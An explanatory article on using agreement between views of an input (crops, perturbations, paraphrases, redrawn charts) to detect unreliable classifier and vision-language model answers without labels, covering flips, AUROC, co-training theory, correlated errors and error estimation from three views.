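# Using agreement between views of an input to detect unreliable model outputs on unlabelled data

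## What is an input view, and what does a change of answer show?

View agreement is a way to look for mistakes in a machine-learning model's answers without having the correct answers. An operator takes one input, makes several versions of it that should have the same correct answer, runs the model on each version and compares the results. If the model labels a photograph "fox" but labels the same photograph "dog" when its edges are trimmed, at least one answer is wrong, and the operator can tell this without knowing which animal is in the picture. Researchers have tried the method on image classifiers, which assign a picture to one class from a fixed list, on language models, and on vision-language models, which answer written questions about pictures.

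A label is the correct answer for an input, usually written down by a person. Developers measure a model's accuracy by running it on a labelled test set and calculating the share of answers that match the labels. Once the model is in use, for example to sort scans in a hospital, the inputs arrive without labels. The measured accuracy then holds only if the new scans resemble the test set. Even then, it is an average, so it doesn't show which scans the model got wrong. In *Classification Confidence Estimation with Test-Time Data-Augmentation*, Bahat and Shakhnarovich (2020) ask how accurate a classifier is on a single scene, across the different ways a camera might have captured it. They have only one unlabelled image of the scene, so they create the others by shifting, zooming and mirroring it.

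### Logits, confidence and margin

A classifier already produces a number that looks like a measure of trust. For each class it computes a raw score, the logit. Suppose the classes are fox, dog and cat, and the logits for a photograph are 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by raising *e* to each logit and dividing by the total:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

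Here the three exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1.11, which add up to 11.21, so the probabilities are 0.66, 0.24 and 0.10. The answer is "fox". The confidence, which many papers call the maximum softmax probability, is 0.66. The margin, which is the gap between the two highest logits, is 1.0. Confidence and margin usually move together, but one can change without the other. For example, raising the cat logit to 1.0 lowers the confidence to 0.58 but leaves the margin at 1.0.

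This arithmetic does not ensure that answers given with a confidence of 0.66 are right 66% of the time. The probabilities of fox, dog and cat add up to one whatever the picture shows, even if it shows a bus.

Confidence and margin also come from a single run on one version of the input. Bahat and Shakhnarovich (2018), in *Confidence from Invariance to Image Transformations*, give an example of what this can miss. A classifier gave two photographs the same confidence but was right about only one. They then blurred each photograph, mirrored it, turned it grey, and altered its contrast and its gamma (a brightness curve). The class probabilities varied widely between versions of the misclassified photograph but hardly changed for the other. They chose the pair to illustrate the idea, so it doesn't show how often the pattern occurs.

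### Partial views and perturbed views

A view is a version of an input, made by removing part of it or altering it slightly, that is expected to have the same right answer as the original.

A partial view leaves out part of the input. A crop trims the border of a photograph, and a mask covers a patch of it with grey. If an input combines several kinds of data, a view can keep one of them, such as a scan without the doctor's note. If the input is a row in a table, such as a loan application with forty entries, a view can keep thirty of them.

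A perturbed view keeps the whole input but changes it slightly. For images, the preprint *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (Kalita and Singh, 2026) uses six: a rotation by two degrees, 10% more brightness, 10% more contrast, faint random noise, a light blur, and JPEG compression at quality 75. For text, the natural perturbed view is a paraphrase. For a chart, it is a redrawing. *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026), also a preprint, plots the same data in eight styles that differ in features such as plotting library, palette, font and gridlines. Because a program draws each chart from known data, all eight are sure to have the same correct answer.

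With photographs, there is no such guarantee that a transformation preserves the content. *Natural and Adversarial Error Detection using Invariance to Image Transformations* (2019) gives no principled definition of a transformation that does, and relies on people recognising one when they see it, which they often can. Mirroring suits images of animals but not handwritten digits, so the 2020 paper by Bahat and Shakhnarovich advises against using it on digits. Whether a transformation preserves the answer can also depend on the question. In an example from *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering* (Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya, 2025), rotating an image doesn't change the answer to "Is there an elephant in the room?" but may change the answer to "Is the ball on the left blue?" Kalita and Singh checked their own views by showing 420 images, 360 of them perturbed, to a vision-language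 model that did not know the original labels. It assigned every image its original class. No human rater repeated the check, so its reliability depends on that model.

A view can also fail by changing the input too little. On one of Kalita and Singh's datasets, which contains retinal scans of 28 by 28 pixels, the two-degree rotation left every image unchanged. Such a view can never produce a flip, so including it inflates the agreement score.

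### What a flip proves

Software testers used this reasoning before it was applied to neural networks. They often have no answer key for a program, so they use metamorphic testing, which checks a relation that correct outputs must satisfy. The survey *Machine Learning Testing* (2019) gives the example sin(*x*) = sin(π − *x*). If a program returns 0.84 for the sine of 1.0 and 0.79 for the sine of 2.14 (π − 1 to two decimals), the tester knows it has a bug without looking up either sine. A wrong program can still satisfy the relation, for example by returning zero for every input.

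The same argument applies to a model. If a question has one right answer and the view preserves it, a model that gives different answers to the original and the view must be wrong on at least one of them. We can tell this without knowing the right answer. In an example from Rosenfeld and colleagues, the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered "yes" to "Are there two monarch butterflies in the image?" and "no" after they shifted the image two pixels to the left. It also answered "no" when they reworded the question to "Does the image show two monarch butterflies?"

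Agreement proves nothing by itself. Like the program that always returns zero, a model can satisfy the relation and be wrong each time. (Under some further conditions agreement does become good evidence, and these need an argument of their own.)

A single right answer can be worded in more than one way, so the comparison has to treat "sofa" and "couch" as the same answer. Numbers read off a chart need a tolerance. Khanbayov and Kurban accept a reading within 5% of the true value, so two readings can differ slightly and both be accepted.

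### One image through eight views

Take the photograph with logits 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1 again and run eight views of it. The numbers are invented.

| View | Fox | Dog | Cat | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation by 2° | 1.9 | 1.1 | 0.1 | fox |
| Brightness up 10% | 2.1 | 1.0 | 0.0 | fox |
| Contrast up 10% | 2.0 | 0.9 | 0.2 | fox |
| Faint noise | 1.4 | 1.6 | 0.2 | dog |
| Light blur | 1.2 | 1.5 | 0.3 | dog |
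| JPEG compression | 1.7 | 1.2 | 0.1 | fox |
| Border cropped | 1.8 | 1.3 | 0.0 | fox |
| Patch masked | 0.9 | 1.7 | 0.2 | dog |

Three of the eight views change the answer from "fox" to "dog". Under noise, for example, fox loses 0.6 and dog gains 0.6, a total shift of 1.2 that exceeds the original margin of 1.0. The other five views keep the original answer, so the view agreement is 5/8, or 0.625. Kalita and Singh measure agreement with the original answer in this way, while Khanbayov and Kurban use the share of views that give the most common answer, which is also 5/8 here. The two measures differ when the original answer is in the minority. If the original answer had been "dog" and the views' answers were the same, the first measure would be 3/8 and the second would still be 5/8.

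Counting the original, the model has given nine answers, six of them "fox" and three "dog". If the animal is a fox, three answers are wrong. If it is a dog, six are wrong, and if it is a cat, all nine are. So at least three are wrong, whatever the animal is. In general, the share of right answers can be no larger than the share of the most common answer. Agreement therefore sets an upper limit on accuracy over the views, but no lower limit. If all nine answers were "fox", the upper limit would be 100%, and the actual accuracy would be 100% if the animal is a fox and zero if it is anything else.

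The ceiling is informative when agreement is low. On Khanbayov and Kurban's charts, models gave more than one answer across the eight drawings for 59% to 73% of questions, depending on the model. For nearly all of those questions, we can tell without labels that at least one answer is wrong. The exceptions are among the numeric questions, about three in ten of the whole set, where slightly different answers can all fall within the tolerance and count as correct.

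### The four cases

Call an answer stable if no view flips it. Stability and correctness then combine in four ways.

| | Original answer right | Original answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Stable** | no alarm, and none needed | no alarm: a stable error |
| **Unstable** | alarm, though the original answer was fine | alarm, and an error caught |

The check distinguishes the rows but not the columns. If the animal in the photograph above is a dog, the three changes of answer have exposed an error, but if it is a fox, they have sent a correct answer to a human reviewer unnecessarily. In the second case the model was wrong on the noisy, blurred and masked versions, but the operator only wanted the answer to the original.

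Stable errors are the harmful case, because they pass the check just as stable correct answers do. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *Consistency Has a Computable Blind Spot*, another preprint, give the example of a model that adds a fixed offset to every value it reads from a logarithmic axis. The model gives the same wrong number when the chart is recoloured or its font is changed. Such errors can be common. When Kalita and Singh ran the image network ResNet-18 on the retinal scans, 37% of its answers were wrong, yet about 90% of its answers on altered scans matched the original answer, excluding the rotation that altered nothing.

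The row an answer falls in also depends on how many views the operator tries. Rosenfeld and colleagues altered each image in 27 ways, some harsher than others, such as pasting red text like "Answer 'No'" over the picture. They ran five models on one benchmark, where a single alteration changed 4% to 9% of answers on average, depending on the model. For 23% to 52% of images, at least one alteration changed the answer. Trying more views therefore moves more answers, both right and wrong, from the top row to the bottom.

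### Changing the input, the output or the model

Two other checks also compare several answers to one question, and people easily confuse them with view agreement.

Resampling draws several answers from a generative model for the same input. A language model picks each word partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is, so eight draws on one question can give eight different answers. An ordinary classifier has no such randomness, so running it eight times on the same image gives the same class every time. If resampling is combined with a change of view, a changed answer could come from either the new view or the random sampling. Rosenfeld and colleagues therefore switched sampling off by default, so that only the changed input could explain a changed answer.

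The third check changes the model. An ensemble is a set of networks that developers train from different random starting points and then run on the same input. Monte Carlo dropout takes less training because it uses a single network, which it runs many times with a random selection of internal units switched off each time. Bahat and Shakhnarovich point out that ensembles require training new networks and dropout requires access to the network's inner layers. Comparing views requires only running the model, so it also works on a model that a company offers through a web interface.

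If a question has one right answer and two answers to it differ, at least one is wrong, whether the answers come from resampling, redrawing the input or asking a second model. But the three methods can detect different errors. A model that misreads a chart because the gridlines run across the bars may well misread it in every resample, since the gridlines stay in place, while a redrawing can remove them. If the model has learned something false, redrawing will not help, but a second model might, provided that it did not learn the same false thing from the same data.

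### Grading a check: AUROC and the risk-coverage curve

Researchers need a labelled dataset to test whether a score such as view agreement picks out wrong answers, even though computing the score doesn't require labels.

AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Suppose a model has answered six questions. The four right answers have view agreement of 1, 1, 0.875 and 0.75. One wrong answer is a stable error with agreement of 1, and the other is the earlier photograph, if the animal was a dog, with 0.625. There are eight pairs of one right and one wrong answer. All four right answers score above the wrong answer at 0.625, which gives 4 points. Two right answers tie with the stable error and the other two score below it, which gives 1 point. AUROC is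 therefore 5/8, or 0.625, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Without the stable error it would be 1. Ties matter more for view agreement than for confidence, because eight views allow only nine possible scores and many answers get the top one.

An operator can use the score to accept the highest-scoring answers and hand the rest to a person. Coverage is the share of answers accepted, risk is the error rate among them, and the risk-coverage curve plots one against the other. With all six answers accepted, risk is 2/6, or 33%. Rejecting the lowest-scoring answer lowers it to 1/5, or 20%. Rejecting a second raises it to 1/4, and a third to 1/3, because the operator now rejects right answers while the stable error has one of the highest scores. With a good score, risk keeps falling as coverage shrinks.

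The area under this curve, AURC, summarises it in one number, and lower is better. *ShiftGuard* (2026) averages the risk over every possible cut-off and treats tied answers as if they came in random order. Calculated this way, the AURC for the six answers is 0.30, compared with 0.33 for a random ranking and 0.09 for a perfect one. Even the perfect ranking cannot reach zero because two of the six answers are wrong, so AURC depends on the model's accuracy as well as the quality of the score. Subtracting the perfect value does not fully remove the effect of accuracy, according to work that *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) reviews. AUROC has a related weakness, since a poor model with many obvious errors can get a higher AUROC than a good model whose few errors are hard to spot. Both measures are safest for comparing two scores on the same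 answers from the same model.

Khanbayov and Kurban's chart experiment makes that kind of comparison between views and resampling. They gave three vision-language models eight redrawings of each chart, then sampled eight answers on one fixed chart, and measured how well agreement in each case ranked right answers above wrong ones. Redrawing did better on all three models, by 0.102 in AUROC overall (95% interval 0.083 to 0.121). If each right answer is paired with each wrong one, redrawing put about ten more pairs in every hundred in the right order. Both methods used eight runs per question, but the comparison is not perfectly even because the resampled answers needed a higher temperature to vary at all. The models also date from 2024 and early 2025.

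## When does agreement between views mean the answer is right?

When a model gives the same answer to two views of an input, it is either right on both or wrong on both. Agreement is good evidence that the answer is right only if the model rarely makes the same mistake on both views. The frequency of shared mistakes depends on how the model's errors on different views are related, as a short calculation with two views and two classes shows.

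### Two views and two classes

Suppose a model sorts photographs into foxes and dogs. An operator runs it on two views of each photograph, uses the answer for view A (which can be the unaltered photograph), and checks it against the answer for view B. The model is wrong on a share *e* of the A views and the same share of the B views. It is wrong on both views for a share *q* of the photographs.

If an error on A made an error on B no more likely, *q* would be *e*². Usually it does make one more likely, and the correlation *r* measures by how much. To picture *r*, imagine that for a share *r* of the photographs the result on B simply repeats the result on A, right or wrong, and that for the rest B is a fresh draw with error rate *e*. The model is then wrong on both views with probability *re* + (1 − *r*)*e*², which rearranges to

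$$q = e^2 + r\,e(1-e)$$

This *r* is the ordinary correlation coefficient between "wrong on A" and "wrong on B", so the formula holds even if no copying takes place.

With two classes, the answers differ exactly when the model is wrong on one view and right on the other. It is wrong on A alone with probability *e* − *q*, and on B alone with the same probability, so the answers disagree with probability 2(*e* − *q*). The check catches an error on A if B is right. The share of errors caught is therefore

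$$\frac{e-q}{e} = (1-e)(1-r)$$

In the picture above, B has to be a fresh draw (probability 1 − *r*) and right (probability 1 − *e*). The results below are for a model that is wrong 10% of the time.

| Error correlation *r* | Wrong on both views | Answers disagree | Errors caught | Agreed answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 18% | 90% | 1.2% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 9% | 45% | 6.0% |
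| 1 | 10% | 0% | 0% | 10% |

If the errors are unrelated, keeping only the agreed answers cuts the error rate from 10% to 1.2%. At a correlation of 0.5, the error rate falls only to 6.0%, and the operator still hands 9% of the photographs to a person. At a correlation of 1, the check never flags anything.

When the model is as likely to be wrong on B alone as on A alone, half of the disagreements are false alarms, however correlated the errors are. The share of false alarms rises if B is harder than A. For example, if the model is wrong on 10% of A views and 20% of B views, and the errors are independent, its answer to A is right in 69% of the disagreements.

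The operator can observe how often the answers disagree but not how often they are wrong. As with the nine answers about the fox photograph, disagreement only sets a minimum for the error rate, here half the disagreement rate. To estimate the error rate itself, the operator needs to know *r*. A disagreement rate of 9% could come from a model with a 10% error rate and a correlation of 0.5 between errors, or from one with a 4.7% error rate and uncorrelated errors. The operator can't distinguish these cases using only two views and no labels.

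### Co-training and independence given the label

Theorists came across this problem while studying co-training, a way to train models on two views of the same input. Blum and Mitchell (1998), in *Combining Labeled and Unlabeled Data with Co-Training*, used it to recognise the home pages of university courses. Each page had two partial views, the words on the page and the words in links to it from other pages. Co-training first trains one classifier on each view with a few labelled pages. Each classifier then labels the unlabelled pages it is most confident about, and both train again on the enlarged set.

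Trained on only 12 labelled pages, the two classifiers together had an error rate of 11.1%. Co-training from the same 12 pages reduced it to 5.0%. Always answering "not a course page" would have given an error rate of 22%. These results are averages over five random splits of one collection of 1,051 pages, so they show that co-training can work but not how often it does.

To explain why it might work, Blum and Mitchell assumed that the views are conditionally independent given the label. Once we know whether a page is a course page, its text tells us nothing more about the words in the links to it. For views *x*₁ and *x*₂ and a label *y*:

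$$P(x_1, x_2 \mid y) = P(x_1 \mid y)\,P(x_2 \mid y)$$

The views may still be correlated across the whole collection, since course pages tend to have course-like text and course-like links. But the label has to account for all of that correlation.

*PAC Generalization Bounds for Co-training* (Dasgupta, Littman and McAllester, 2001) shows that agreement between two classifiers is evidence that they are right when they see different views of the input and those views have nothing in common except the label. Under that condition, the classifiers can agree more often than chance only if both follow the label.

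Their bound makes this exact. Leave sampling error aside, and take all the inputs on which classifier B answers "fox". Let *u* be the share of these on which classifier A answers something else. If *u* is below one half for "fox", and the same holds for every other class, then A's error rate on foxes is at most

$$\frac{u}{1-2u}$$

Because the views are independent given the label, A makes errors at the same rate on the foxes that B recognises as on all foxes. Each error on a fox that B recognises is a disagreement, so *u* is at least A's error rate on foxes multiplied by the share of B's "fox" answers that are correct. Dasgupta and colleagues show that this share is at least 1 − 2*u*, so dividing *u* by 1 − 2*u* gives the bound.

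If the two classifiers disagree on 2% of inputs, the error rate is at most 2.1%. If they disagree on 18%, as in the top row of the table, the bound is 28%, although the true error rate there is 10%. The bound is loose because it doesn't assume that the classifiers are equally accurate or that each is equally accurate on both classes. On a finite sample, the bound also includes a correction that shrinks as the amount of unlabelled data grows.

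Two classifiers that always answer "fox" agree perfectly, but they fail the requirement that *u* be small for every class because they never answer "dog". The bound can't distinguish two classifiers that both swap "fox" and "dog" from two that get them right, because both pairs agree equally often. Unlabelled data can therefore show that the classifiers have found the two groups, but matching the names to the groups takes a few labelled examples.

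### How strong the assumption is

Two views can be exactly independent given the label in an artificial case. If a random grammar generates sentences by choosing a type of phrase and then filling in the phrase and its surroundings separately, the two are independent given the type. For web pages, Blum and Mitchell at first found the independence assumption somewhat plausible, because different people write a page and the links to it, but then explained why it is "not really so plausible after all".

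Their reason is that the assumption would make learning almost too easy. If it held, there would be only one way to divide the pages into two non-empty groups so that both views always indicate the same group. Unlabelled pages alone would then reveal the division between course pages and the rest. *A Discriminative Model for Semi-Supervised Learning*, by Balcan and Blum, shows that co-training under the independence assumption needs only one labelled example for classifiers that draw a straight boundary.

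Real web pages can be divided in other ways. Blum and Mitchell's pages came from four universities, and the word "Cornell" might well appear both on a page and in the links to it. Two classifiers that sorted pages by university could then agree almost perfectly without distinguishing course pages from other pages. Dasgupta and colleagues also say that the assumption is at best approximately true in practice.

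Two crops of one dog photograph are far from independent, even when we know the animal is a dog. They show the same animal under the same light, often with the same stretch of fur in both, so if one crop shows red fur, the other probably does too. If the model associates red fur with foxes, it is likely to be wrong on both crops.

Errors on different views can be correlated just because some photographs are harder than others in every view. Suppose one photograph in ten shows an animal of unusual colour, such as a grey fox or a red dog, and the model is wrong on 73% of the views of these animals and 3% of the views of all the others. Suppose also that within each photograph the errors on different views are unrelated. The overall error rate is 0.1 × 0.73 + 0.9 × 0.03, or 10%. The model is wrong on both of two views with probability 0.1 × 0.73² + 0.9 × 0.03², or 5.4%, so the correlation is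 0.49. This puts the model in the middle row of the table, even though an error on one view of a photograph does not make an error on another view of it more likely.

Across all photographs, 6% of the agreed answers are wrong. Among the unusual animals, 88% of them are wrong, so for an animal such as a grey fox, agreement is evidence against the answer. Taking a majority vote over three views does not help either, since it is wrong on 82% of the unusual animals, compared with 73% for a single view.

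Views from different instruments should share fewer causes of error. Blum and Mitchell suggest the picture and sound of a television broadcast, or a robot's camera, sonar and laser readings of a doorway. Poor light would spoil the robot's camera image but not its sonar reading. They offer these examples as conjectures and did not measure how related the errors would be.

### Expansion, a weaker condition

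Later work on co-training relied on weaker assumptions than independence between the views. Wang and Zhou (2017) review this work in *Theoretical Foundation of Co-Training and Disagreement-Based Algorithms*. Abney found that co-training can succeed when the views are weakly dependent given the label. Balcan, Blum and Yang (2004), in *Co-Training and Expansion*, then replaced independence with a condition they call expansion.

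Roughly, expansion means that confidence in one view keeps leading to new examples in the other. For any group of course pages that the page classifier recognises and any group that the link classifier recognises, a reasonable share of course pages must fall into exactly one of the two groups, unless the groups already cover nearly all course pages. The classifier that recognises such a page can label it for the one that does not. If the pages formed separate clusters, with the same pages recognised in both views and no overlap between clusters, training would not get beyond the first cluster. Balcan and colleagues show that expansion is sufficient, given a strong enough learning method on each view, and to some extent necessary.

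Expansion helps less with checking a finished model. It describes how correct labels spread through a data set during training, provided the classifiers start from correct labels and can learn each view well. It does not imply that a fixed model's errors on two views are unrelated. An operator who knew that the fox photographs satisfied expansion would still not know whether *r* was 0 or 0.5. (A related condition does appear in the theory of models that train on their own predictions.)

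### Estimating error rates from three views

With a third view, the operator can drop the assumption that the model is equally accurate on each. Keep two classes, and suppose that the errors on the three views are unrelated, with rates *e*₁, *e*₂ and *e*₃. The answers to views 1 and 2 agree if both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement rate is

$$a_{12} = (1-e_1)(1-e_2) + e_1e_2$$

Multiplying out gives a simpler relation:

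$$2a_{12} - 1 = (1-2e_1)(1-2e_2)$$

The quantity 1 − 2*e* measures how much better than a coin toss the model does on a view. It is 1 for a perfect model and 0 for guessing. The relation has the same form for the other two pairs. If we multiply the two equations that contain view 1 and divide by the one that does not, views 2 and 3 cancel:

$$(1-2e_1)^2 = \frac{(2a_{12}-1)(2a_{13}-1)}{2a_{23}-1}$$

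Every term on the right-hand side of the formula can be computed from unlabelled data. Suppose the true error rates are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. The operator does not know these rates but observes agreement rates of 0.74 between views 1 and 2, 0.66 between views 1 and 3, and 0.62 between views 2 and 3. The formula gives 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64, whose square root is 0.8, so *e*₁ is 0.1. The same calculation for the other views gives 0.2 and 0.3.

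The square root could also be −0.8, which would make the error rates 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. A model with those rates would produce the same agreement, so the operator has to assume that the model does better than chance.

Suppose three views each have an error rate of 10%, and every pair of errors has a correlation of 0.5. From the table, each pair of answers agrees 91% of the time. The formula then gives (1 − 2*e*)² = 0.82 and an estimated error rate of 4.7%, less than half the true value. More data makes the estimate more precise but does not move it towards 10%.

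Errors can be correlated even when the views are independent given the label. For example, suppose half the animals are dogs and half are foxes, and the model is wrong on 20% of the views of dogs but never wrong on foxes. The overall error rate is 10%, but an error on one view shows that the animal is a dog, which makes an error on another view more likely. The correlation between errors is 0.11, and the formula puts the error rate at 8.8%. The formula is exact only if the model has the same error rate on both classes.

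### Testing the estimate on real classifiers

Platanios, Blum and Mitchell (2014), in *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data*, tried the three-view formula on the Never Ending Language Learning system (NELL), a program that sorts noun phrases from the web into categories such as "city" and "beverage". Several classifiers classify each phrase using different partial views. One uses the adjectives that occur with the phrase, another the verbs, another the surrounding words and phrases, and another the spelling. Platanios and colleagues used about 20,000 labelled phrases for each of 15 categories, but only to check the estimates.

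With three of the classifiers and the assumption that their errors were unrelated, the formula's estimates of the error rates were off by 2.82 percentage points on average. That is a large error, because many of the true rates were below 10%, and some estimates fell outside the possible range of 0 to 50%. NELL's developers had tried to make the classifiers err independently but had not succeeded. On average, the rate at which two classifiers were wrong together differed from what independence predicts by 8.2 times the predicted rate. A joint error rate cannot be negative, so it can fall below the prediction by at most the predicted rate itself. An average that high must therefore come from pairs that were wrong together far more often than by chance. For two classifiers that are each wrong 5% of the time, a joint error rate that far above the prediction would mean a correlation of about 0.43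 between their errors.

Platanios and colleagues therefore proposed a method that does not assume the errors are independent. Four classifiers have 15 unknown error rates, one for each classifier and one for each group that might be wrong together, but only 11 agreement rates, so infinitely many sets of error rates fit. The method picks the set in which the errors are closest to independent. On NELL, it reduced the average miss from 2.82 points to 0.49, although the comparison is a little uneven because the new method used four classifiers and the formula used three. It also ranked the classifiers correctly in all 15 categories.

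Preferring independence is still an assumption, and it can fail. For the three views with a 10% error rate and a correlation of 0.5, unrelated errors at a rate of 4.7% reproduce every agreement rate exactly, so the method would return 4.7% instead of the true 10%. With four or more views, if some pairs share more errors than others, there may be no set of independent errors that matches all the agreement rates, and then the estimates have to allow for dependence. Extra classifiers improved the estimates on the paper's second data set, where the task was to match brain scans to passages from a novel and each classifier used a different description of the text. The estimates were off by an average of 11 points with four classifiers and 4.4 with eight.

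If the model errs more on one class than another, three views can still be enough to estimate its error rates, provided the operator uses the full pattern of answers. With two classes and three views, there are eight possible patterns, from "fox, fox, fox" to "dog, dog, dog". Their frequencies must add up to one, so only seven can vary freely. There are also seven unknowns: the share of foxes, and each view's error rates on foxes and on dogs. Two views give only three free frequencies for five unknowns.

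Steinhardt and Liang (2016), in *Unsupervised Risk Estimation Using Only Conditional Independence Structure*, prove the general result for any number of classes. If three views are independent given the label, unlabelled data determine each view's confusion matrix, which records how often the model gives each answer for each true class. As before, the data don't determine which class is which. If the meanings of 0 and 1 were swapped between training and use, the unlabelled data would not reveal it. Their method chooses the assignment of class names that gives the lowest error, which is correct if the model at least roughly matches the labels.

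The result holds however the model was built, and even under distribution shift, when the new data differ from the training data. The amount of data required grows with the number of classes and becomes very large if a class is rare or the model's answers hardly distinguish two classes.

All of this again assumes that the views are independent given the label, and Steinhardt and Liang explain how that assumption can fail. People write the digit 4 in more than one way, and if one part of the image shows an open top, the rest probably fits that style, so the parts are related even among images of a 4. They show that independence within each style is enough, provided that the views carry enough information to tell the styles apart. In the earlier example, this would mean treating red dogs and brown dogs as separate groups. An operator would have to know that such groups exist, or at least choose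 how many to allow for.

Knowledge from outside the comparison can help detect errors that every view shares. Platanios, Poon and colleagues (2017), in a later paper also called *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data*, add logical constraints between categories, such as that nothing can be both a city and a drug. If the classifiers all agree that a phrase names a city and all agree that it names a drug, at least one of those unanimous answers is wrong.

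### Many classes and scattered errors

Errors are hardest to detect from view agreement when there are only two classes, because a model that is wrong on both views must predict the same wrong class for each. With more classes, it may predict two different wrong classes, and the check then flags the disagreement.

Let *m* be the chance that two wrong answers to the same input are identical. The model gives the same wrong answer twice with probability *qm*, so the share of errors caught rises from 1 − *q*/*e* to 1 − *qm*/*e*. The next table uses an error rate of 10% and a correlation of 0.5.

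| How wrong answers fall | *m* | Errors caught | Agreed answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always on the same wrong class | 1 | 45% | 6.0% |
| Evenly on two wrong classes | 1/2 | 73% | 3.1% |
| Evenly on nine wrong classes | 1/9 | 94% | 0.7% |

Correlated errors do less damage if the wrong answers differ between views. But the wrong answers are least likely to differ when errors are strongly correlated, which is when it would help most. Whatever makes a model fail on every view may also push it towards one particular wrong answer. For example, a red dog looks like a fox in every crop, so the views can agree on the wrong answer. The total number of classes therefore matters less than the number that the model confuses with the right one.

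### Concentrated answers and correct answers

Khanbayov and Kurban, in their preprint on redrawn charts, turn this into a condition for a single input. If a model were run on endless views of one chart, the answer it gave most often would be the modal answer, and the fraction of views on which it gave that answer would be the modal share. View agreement estimates the modal share. A high modal share means that the answers are concentrated, but they can still be wrong. A model that gives the right answer on 55% of views and various wrong answers on the rest has a lower modal share than a model that gives the same wrong answer on 95% of views.

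A wrong answer can only reach a high share if it collects most of the wrong answers. Suppose we know that no single wrong answer accounts for more than 1/*L* of them. Write *p* for the share of views on which the model is right, so that all the wrong answers together have a share of 1 − *p*. If the modal answer is wrong, its share is

$$\pi \le \frac{1-p}{L} \le \frac{1}{L}$$

So a modal answer with a share above 1/*L* must be right. If *L* is 2, no wrong answer takes more than half of the wrong total, and any answer with a share above 50% is right. If *L* is 3, the threshold falls to a third. If *L* is 1, one wrong answer may take the whole wrong total, so even full agreement doesn't guarantee that the answer is right. *L* is always 1 for a yes-or-no question, because there is only one wrong answer.

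The proof concerns the true modal share over infinitely many views. A small sample of views tends to overstate this share, because chance has usually helped the answer that comes out on top. Khanbayov and Kurban work through a case in which four answers have true shares of 50%, 20%, 20% and 10%. The observed modal share averages 54% with eight views and 67% with two. If *L* were 2, the true modal share of 50% would be exactly on the threshold and the operator would have no certificate, yet the observed share would often be above the threshold.

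They also describe a measure without this bias, the share of pairs of views that agree. In the fox photograph with five "fox" and three "dog" answers, 13 of the 28 pairs agree, or 46%, compared with a modal share of 62.5%. The pairwise share estimates a different quantity, which is never larger than the true modal share, so an operator who switches measures cannot simply keep the same alarm level.

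The greater difficulty is that calculating *L* requires the label, because we have to separate the wrong answers from the right one. Suppose a model answers "fox" on 60% of views, "dog" on 20% and "cat" on 20%. If the animal is a fox, the wrong answers split evenly between dog and cat, so *L* is 2, the threshold is 50%, and "fox" passes. If the animal is a dog, "fox" makes up three quarters of the wrong answers, so *L* is 1.33, the threshold is 75%, and "fox" fails. The observed answers are the same in both cases. Assuming that *L* is 2 already rules out the dog and the cat, so the operator has assumed the conclusion that the certificate is meant to establish.

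Khanbayov and Kurban suggest measuring *L* on data with known answers and applying the resulting threshold elsewhere. This works only if the errors elsewhere are at least as scattered, which again can't be confirmed from unlabelled data. A threshold based on a typical *L* can fail even on the data used to measure it. On their charts, among the non-numeric questions whose modal answer was wrong, the median *L* was between 1.33 and 1.50, depending on the model, which puts the threshold at 67% to 75%. But in 27% to 31% of those cases, a single wrong answer made up the whole wrong total, so no threshold below 100% would rule out a confident mistake.

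## How is a consistency check built and its alarm set?

An operator without labels can rank inputs by agreement and send the lowest-ranked ones to a person, but cannot know how much agreement would guarantee a right answer. To build the check, the operator chooses the views, checks that they preserve the right answer, runs the model on them and turns its answers into a score. They then decide which scores raise an alarm and what happens to the flagged inputs.

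### Choosing the views

A view that never changes an answer wastes a run of the model. A view that alters the input too much does more harm. It may remove what the question is about, as when a crop cuts the fox out of a photograph. Or it may leave the fox visible to a person but distort the image so much that the model's right answers are as likely to change as its wrong ones.

The size of the pixel change is a poor guide to how many answers flip. Kalita and Singh measured both for their six views. The distance in the table is the square root of the summed squared pixel differences at the network's input, with pixel values from 0 to 1. The flip rates are averages over four image networks. CIFAR-10 contains 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten classes, and the retinal scans are those from the earlier example.

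| View | CIFAR-10: distance | CIFAR-10: flips | Retinal scans: distance | Retinal scans: flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation by 2° | 15.2 | 9.8% | 0.0 | 0.0% |
| Brightness up 10% | 19.1 | 2.8% | 8.3 | 3.7% |
| Faint noise | 2.6 | 6.1% | 2.6 | 21.9% |
| Contrast up 10% | 7.6 | 2.5% | 5.4 | 3.6% |
| Light blur | 5.5 | 9.1% | 6.1 | 14.9% |
| JPEG compression | 9.3 | 21.7% | 0.6 | 2.3% |

Views that work on one kind of image may be useless on another. On CIFAR-10, JPEG compression changes an image half as much as brightening does but flips nearly eight times as many answers. On the retinal scans, compression flips hardly any answers, while faint noise flips more than a fifth.

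The zeros for rotation come from rounding. Kalita and Singh's rotation gives each pixel the value of the nearest pixel in the original. Turning a 28-pixel image by two degrees moves even its outermost pixels by less than half a pixel, so every pixel keeps its old value. In a 32-pixel image, the outermost pixels move slightly more than half a pixel, so the image changes.

An operator can repeat this audit on a few hundred of their own unlabelled inputs, drop any view that changes no answers and look closely at any view with a high flip rate, because many of its flips may be false alarms. Compression flipped the answer on 21.7% of CIFAR-10 images, but the four networks were wrong on about 14% of the originals. Even if compression flipped every wrong answer, it must also have flipped right answers on about another 8% of images, so more than a third of its alarms were false.

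Making the views stronger did not help. Kalita and Singh applied all six views at five strengths to 14 networks trained on CIFAR-10. Their score, which combines whether the predicted label stays the same with how much the confidence changes, had an AUROC of 0.903 at the mildest setting and 0.755 at the strongest. When they chose the strength on separate images, they picked the mildest setting in 40 of 42 runs. They checked whether the views preserved the image's content only for the mild ones, so the result doesn't show whether the strong views changed the right answer or only disrupted the networks' predictions.

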